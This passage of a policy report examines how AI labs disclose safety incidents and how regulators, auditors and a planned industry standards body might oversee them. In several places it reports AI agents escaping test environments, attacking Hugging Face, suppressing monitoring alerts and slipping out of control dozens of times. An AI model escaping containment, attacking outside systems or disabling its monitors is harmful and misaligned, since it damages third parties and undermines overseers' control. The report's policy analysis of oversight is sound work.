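| Risks to consumers (2026) | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named | Not named |

The FTC seems to have chosen companies for each inquiry based more on their business than on their safety record. Its 2024 inquiry covered Anthropic because Amazon and Google had invested billions in it. Its 2025 inquiry, into chatbots, covered Meta and xAI, which had published their safety frameworks late. It left out Anthropic, probably because Anthropic's products were less popular with children.

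The FTC's 2026 inquiry is harder to interpret. Both companies had reported that their AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). But the FTC opened its investigation sometime that summer, and the companies' main disclosures began in late July, so the investigation may have come first. The FTC has not said which conduct it is examining, and opening an inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing.

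### How disclosing incidents gives authorities grounds to act

A lab that detects and publishes its own failures can end up giving officials a case against it:

1. The lab monitors its AI agents and finds incidents that a less careful lab would miss.
2. It publishes them, and officials learn of conduct they can investigate.
3. Officials compare the incidents with the lab's earlier promises about safety. If the two don't match, they can argue that the lab misled the public.
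4. They demand the lab's unpublished records, and perhaps those of outside evaluators. The FTC also planned to request information from METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).
5. Whatever the lab left out of its public account becomes further evidence against it.

Most of this happened to OpenAI in California. In July 2026, hundreds of its agents got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. He accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safeguards.

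Bonta used OpenAI's own publications against it. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he cited OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and research it published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem every major lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July.

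However, OpenAI probably couldn't have avoided the case by staying silent. California Attorney General Bonta says in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when the victim, Hugging Face, told it days afterward. Since Hugging Face already knew, the attack would probably have become public anyway.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. The company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He says it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are true, OpenAI's trouble comes at least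 partly from withholding information, which gives other labs a reason to disclose more.

Anthropic had also reported attacks by its agents, but California's suit names only OpenAI, which suggests that disclosure alone does not lead to a lawsuit. However, the attack on Hugging Face was unusually large, and its size, rather than either company's candour, might explain why only OpenAI was sued.

### Which incidents would a lab keep quiet about?

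A lab's incentive to disclose depends on how likely outsiders are to find out. Let D be the expected penalty if it publishes an incident, H the penalty if it hides the incident and gets caught, and q the chance of getting caught. If penalties are all it cares about, it publishes only when

D < q × H.

Suppose publishing costs $2 million and getting caught costs $10 million. The lab saves money by publishing if the chance of getting caught is above 20 percent. The chance is well above that when an agent attacks another company, because the victim will probably notice. But if an agent disables a monitor inside the lab and harms nobody, the chance might be only 5 percent. Hiding the incident then has an expected cost of $500,000, so the lab saves money by keeping quiet. Penalties for disclosure would therefore suppress reports of near misses, which are among the most useful a regulator can get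 because they arrive before anyone is hurt.

The EPA's Audit Policy addresses this by cutting D for polluters that report themselves. California sued OpenAI under general consumer protection and nuisance laws, which offer no such reduction. The consumer protection law allows penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The suit names two OpenAI entities, so if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each entity, the total would be only $400,000. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. California also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost it far more.

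Public incident counts can also make a lab look worse for monitoring its agents well. For example, two labs might each lose control of their agents 100 times in a year, with one detecting 80 of these incidents because it has good monitoring and the other detecting 10. If both publish everything they find, the lab with better monitoring will appear eight times as dangerous. Officials who relied on the published counts would punish the wrong lab and give both labs a reason to monitor less.

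Bonta faults OpenAI for ignoring or missing signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. If courts accept this argument, weak monitoring will be a legal risk too, and labs will have less to gain from not knowing about such escapes. But an attorney general usually learns about poor monitoring only after something has gone badly wrong. Regular outside testing, with the same tests for every lab, would allow a fairer comparison.

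### Europe's promise to companies that sign

The European Union has made the clearest promise of gentler treatment. When it published its Code of Practice in July 2025, the European Commission said that companies that signed would face less paperwork and have more legal certainty. Its AI Office would mainly check whether they were following the Code. A company that refused to sign could expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the office would know less about how it was complying with the AI Act. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments under the Code when setting fines.

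Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

This is close to the cooperative regulation that Scholz described. It is also more dependable than an American official's goodwill, because the Commission set out its terms in advance and offered them to everyone. But a lab qualifies for those terms by signing, even if it moved late. xAI could get much the same treatment on safety as Anthropic by signing the same chapter, although its first framework came 17 months after Anthropic's. An early mover benefits mainly because it already does much of what the Code requires, so complying is easier.

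The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. The four months since then are very little time for a difference between Meta and the signatories to appear, and the AI Office's requests for information are not normally public. Researchers would eventually need to compare how many requests Meta and the signatories receive for similar models. That comparison would need care because Meta has fought the Commission over privacy and competition for years, and officials might have watched it closely even if it had signed.

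### Small numbers, politics and capability

With only five companies, chance alone could produce a striking pattern. An agency that picked two of the five at random would pick the two earliest movers one time in ten. The hostile acts are also not independent. The attack on Hugging Face led to California's suit and added to the concern surrounding the FTC's inquiry, so counting the suit and the inquiry as separate evidence against early movers would exaggerate the pattern.

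A few cases are enough to reject the strongest version of the goodwill theory, that early investment protects a lab from severe government action. But they can't rule out a weaker version, that Anthropic and OpenAI would have fared even worse without their testing teams and frameworks. Nobody can observe how the Commerce Department would have treated Mythos if its developer had never worked with CAISI.

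Politics explains some of the differences. A Republican administration took the harshest steps against Anthropic, after a public quarrel over military uses, while a Democratic attorney general sued OpenAI. The administration also opposes state AI laws of the kind Anthropic supported in California. The appeals court found no link between Anthropic's views on regulation and its exclusion from the Pentagon, but it did not rule on the export directive. Anthropic signed its first American testing agreement under the Biden administration, and a lab's standing with one government may not help it much with the next.

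How governments treat a lab also depends on its products. OpenAI has the most widely used chatbot, which exposes it to more complaints from the public. The suits by at least eight states concern harm to ChatGPT's users, including children, and have little to do with when OpenAI published a framework.

The comparison is difficult mainly because the labs that moved first also build some of the most capable models. A company whose models could help carry out cyberattacks has more reason to test them early, and governments have more reason to intervene. Officials worried about Mythos because it could find security flaws that other models missed. A weaker model would not have prompted an export directive, even if its maker had done little testing. A better test would be how the same officials respond if Meta or xAI releases a model as far ahead of its rivals at hacking as Mythos was in April 2026.

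## Who will audit the AI labs, and could the labs capture the auditors?

External auditors could give governments a fairer way to compare labs than counting the incidents each lab chooses to publish. In late 2026, six American companies promised to hire auditors, while three of them were planning a body that would decide who is qualified to audit.

### The promise to the White House

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. It has four layers, whose wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

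1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

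The companies were already doing some of this or had promised to, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If Congress did so, another rule would be based on company practice.

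On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

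The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors don't have to finish by any particular date. The four layers and the deadlines also don't specify what standard the auditors will apply, which records they can see, whether they will publish anything, or what happens if a company fails.

The phrase "operating as intended" could make the audits weak. Suppose a company designs a monitor to flag an AI agent only after the agent has tried 100 times to break into an outside system. An auditor could confirm that the monitor does this and give it a clean report, even though an agent might succeed on its third try.

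Several layers of control can also fail together. In 2012 JPMorgan had risk managers, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board risk committee, but still approved a faulty model that halved its reported trading risk.

### A standards body modelled on Wall Street's

Auditors need a standard to check against, and the labs want a say in writing it. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted outsiders to test models before release and a single body to set standards. They disagreed about how much power to give the government. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory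 Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

The White House drafted an order for a regulator that government and industry would run together. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, as 李 (2026) reports for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

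On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with its competitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing, write incident-reporting rules and set qualifications for auditors. It would also turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

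FINRA is private too, but the government controls it much more closely. The SEC approves its rules, inspects it and hears appeals against its penalties. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels has to leave that business.

| | FINRA | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Undecided |
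| Funding | Fees based on members' revenue, staff and trading, plus fines | Not announced |
| Government supervisor | SEC | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion, and bans on individuals | Not set out |

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, also notes that the planned authority may have little power to enforce its standards. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could put pressure on a poorly run plant because a federal regulator could shut the plant down. An AI developer that ignored the new authority might lose only its membership.

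FINRA missed a major fraud despite its powers. Allen Stanford's brokerage sold about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from his own bank in Antigua. FINRA's 2009 review of its failures found that at least five sources had warned it about the certificates between 2003 and 2005, but some staff had doubted that the certificates fell within their authority. The SEC had suspected Stanford since 1997 and was also slow to act, so government supervision doesn't guarantee prompt action either.

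Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator under White House control. The government's erratic treatment of Anthropic in 2026 lends this argument some support. But a body can be independent of the White House and still be accountable to someone other than its members. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in July that a FINRA-style regulator's success would depend on such design choices.

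### The antitrust problem

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

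Customers can lose if competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, much as they do when competitors fix prices. But several executives can call for a slowdown without agreeing to one, so the subscribers will need evidence of an agreement. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the labs discussed a standards body in private before Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing. Talks about testing standards are much easier to defend than talks about how fast to release products.

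Stock exchanges once faced a similar problem. The New York Stock Exchange had ordered its members to cut their telephone links with two outside brokers, without giving the brokers a hearing. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this broke antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review the decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let the exchange fix its members' commission rates because the SEC supervised them.

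An AI authority without a government supervisor would therefore have less legal protection if it punished a developer. Courts often accept private safety standards with a good justification and a fair procedure, so the authority could still publish tests and certify auditors. Telling its members to stop dealing with a developer that failed an audit would be riskier, but that is the kind of penalty that would make its standards matter.

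### Who accuses the labs of capture?

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Two years later David Sacks, then advising Trump on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, has made a similar charge against the leading labs.

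Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, because they were among its most important customers, and that it had supported exempting smaller companies from California's SB 53. Altman wrote in November 2023 that "regulatory capture is bad" and that rules should not apply to less capable models.

Both sides have commercial interests in the dispute. Meta and Cohere compete with the labs they accuse, and Sacks is a technology investor. But the labs' support for small-company exemptions is evidence in their favour.

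李 reports that the planned standards authority's first round of evaluations will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The authority would not raise their costs at first. But it would decide which models need evaluation, and it could include theirs later, after the founders had written the tests. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry, and Lall's account of the large banks' head start on Basel II gives them reason to.

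The labs first wanted federal oversight and turned to self-regulation after that plan stalled. A company trying to forestall a law would be unlikely to ask for a regulator, though it might ask for one whose rules it expected to write.

Industry can also use its influence to keep regulation weak. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On the day of the White House signing, Trump promised not to restrict AI's development. There is no evidence that the gift affected this policy, which Trump may have favoured anyway. If it did, that would be corrosive capture, in which industry weakens the rules, rather than the heavy regulation Sacks complained about.

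### What researchers have found

Specialists in AI policy also worried more about weak rules than about strict ones. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about capture in the United States. The experts were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. They most often named these channels of influence:

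| Channel | How it works | Experts who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and similar campaigning | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Using prestige to win officials' trust | 7 |
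| Media capture | Shaping press coverage | 7 |

These numbers count how many experts thought of each channel, not how much it changes policy. Lobbying leaves records and funding leaves acknowledgements in papers, so experts may notice them more easily than a quiet decision to withhold a test result. Still, the top of the list fits the history of written safety frameworks, which the labs had settled on as the main tool of safety policy two years before California required them.

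Companies present evaluations and alignment techniques (methods of making a model behave as its developers intend) as protection for the public. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that this work can also direct officials towards voluntary standards that industry controls. Trump's defence of the White House commitment fits this argument well. He said it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

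The same safety work can also make regulation easier. California legislators could require frameworks because companies had shown they could write them, and Illinois then added an audit. To show that safety work had displaced regulation, researchers would need a case where lawmakers were ready to pass a stricter rule but dropped it because of that work. The White House's draft order comes close, but 李 says opposition from Meta and Nvidia stalled it, not the labs' safety work.

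*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests one route to information capture, public comments. The researchers collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the evidence each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture.

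This is encouraging, but it conflicts with Wagner's findings on air pollution rules less than it might seem to. Wagner was concerned about the volume of material, and comparing comments of equal length removes differences in volume. Industry's biggest advantage in those rules also came from contacts with the agency before it published a proposal, and public comments don't record those contacts. A company's most valuable information may be unpublished, leaving it nothing to cite. Tran and colleagues measured what commenters supplied, not whether agencies followed it.

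### People who move between the labs and their overseers

Some contributors to the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 have since moved to labs or to a state agency. Several people being discussed for posts at the standards authority also have ties to the labs or to organisations that check them. 金融界 reports that the three labs approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Possible science advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, the government's testing centre. According to 李, the group had not yet approached everyone on its list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

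Barnes and Christiano are on such lists because they know a lot about testing AI. But if Barnes took the post, the head of an organisation that evaluates labs would help set the standards for evaluators. Christiano would be advising both the industry's and the government's testing bodies while helping to govern one of the companies they test. Disclosure and recusal rules would reduce these conflicts. Excluding everyone with connections would probably leave too few qualified people, as the Drug Research Board argued about drug experts in the 1960s.

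### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

Under the White House commitment, each company finds its own auditor. An auditor that reports a serious fault may lose the client. Let V be the value of the future work it would lose, q the chance that a fault it hides later comes to light, and L what it would lose if that happened. If money is all it cares about, it reports the fault only when

q × L > V.

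Suppose an auditor makes $4 million a year in profit from auditing a lab and expects to keep the contract for five years. If reporting a fault would lose it the contract, it would give up $20 million. If a hidden fault has a 10 percent chance of coming to light, the auditor has a financial reason to report it only if exposure would cost more than $200 million. A small auditor may not have that much to lose. With only six signatories, each client is also a sixth of the market that the commitment creates. If someone other than the labs assigned the auditors and paid them the same regardless of their findings, they would lose almost nothing by reporting a fault, and a small penalty for hiding one would be enough to make them report it.

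An experiment in India suggests that auditors report more honestly when they are chosen, paid and checked independently of the firms they audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat that normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

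The experiment selected factories at random, so it provides much better evidence than a comparison of firms that chose different auditors. But it changed several things at once, so it can't show how much randomly assigning auditors would achieve without the repeat measurements. Smoke is also easier to measure twice than the quality of a lab's monitoring.

### What may the auditor see and publish?

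An honest auditor still needs access to evidence that the lab hasn't published. If California's allegation about OpenAI's unpublished incidents is true, an auditor working from public documents would have missed about two thirds of the times the company lost control of its agents. To find the rest, it would need the agents' raw logs and the power to choose which ones to read. It would also need to question staff privately and test models with their safeguards removed.

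Companies have good reasons to keep some of what an auditor sees secret. A full account of a weakness in a lab's monitoring could help attackers, and model weights are worth stealing. An auditor could read such material on the company's premises and publish only its conclusions. The company could ask the auditor to remove a dangerous detail, but not to soften a finding the way Monsanto persuaded Industrial Bio-Test to. A regulator that received the unredacted report could check that the company had redacted only secrets.

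Auditors also need oversight. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect accounting firms under the SEC's supervision. In AI, the planned standards authority would decide who may audit, but those auditors would inspect the three labs that founded it, among others. A certified auditor that was hard on all three could have its own qualifications reviewed as a result.

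### Four alternatives

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that the government license private regulators and require each AI company to buy the services of one. The government would set the results the regulators had to achieve, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so his own company would be among those regulated.

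Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers, who in return would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A third option is for the state to assign auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. A fourth is for public institutes such as CAISI to do the testing themselves.

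| Proposal | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private regulators | The company, from those with a licence | The company | The government, by results |
| Ball's private governance | The company, if it takes part | The company | The government |
| Assigned auditors | The state | The companies, through a common fund | The state, by repeating some checks |
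| Public testing institute | Nobody; officials do the work | Mainly taxpayers | The legislature and the courts |

Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators for AI and withdraw the licences of those with poor results. Credit rating agencies held a similar position in 2006. The SEC officially recognised them and regulators relied on their ratings, but the banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating that year were later downgraded. The ratings looked fine until house prices fell, and an AI regulator's methods could look fine until a catastrophe. The plan would work better if the government judged regulators on near misses, such as agents escaping from tests, which happen often enough to be counted.

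Drug and chemical companies gained from Industrial Bio-Test's false results and had little reason to expose them. Under a private governance scheme like Ball's, the government could withdraw an untrustworthy certifier's authorisation, and its clients would then risk losing their legal protection. That risk would give a client such as Syntex, which toured the laboratory and noticed nothing, a good reason to look harder before signing with a certifier. But it would also give a client that discovered fraud after signing a new reason to keep quiet. The most careless developers could also stay out of the scheme and accept the risk of lawsuits.

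German banks could not choose their supervisors, but the supervisors still failed to prevent the banks' loan models from underestimating risk. Assigning auditors to AI labs would therefore remove one reason to overlook problems, but it would not give the auditors the skill to find them. Assignment can also be hard to enact. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to securities, but the final law called for an SEC study of the idea, and the SEC never set up the system.

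**Public institutes and the Cutter vaccine.** In 1955, the government had a laboratory and the power to hold back vaccines, but it did not stop Cutter's contaminated batches. A public tester has no client to please, but it can lack the staff, time or methods to catch a fault. According to 李, some members of the group planning the standards authority doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex testing. They would like to add tests to CAISI's, though nobody has settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

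A new administration can also weaken a public institute by changing what it tests, as happened when CAISI renegotiated its agreements with the labs. Combining the institute with assigned auditors would give some protection. The auditors could read a lab's internal records throughout the year while the institute tested the lab's models directly. If an auditor approved a lab's monitoring and the institute's testers then got an agent past it, officials would know the audit had missed something without relying on the lab to tell them.
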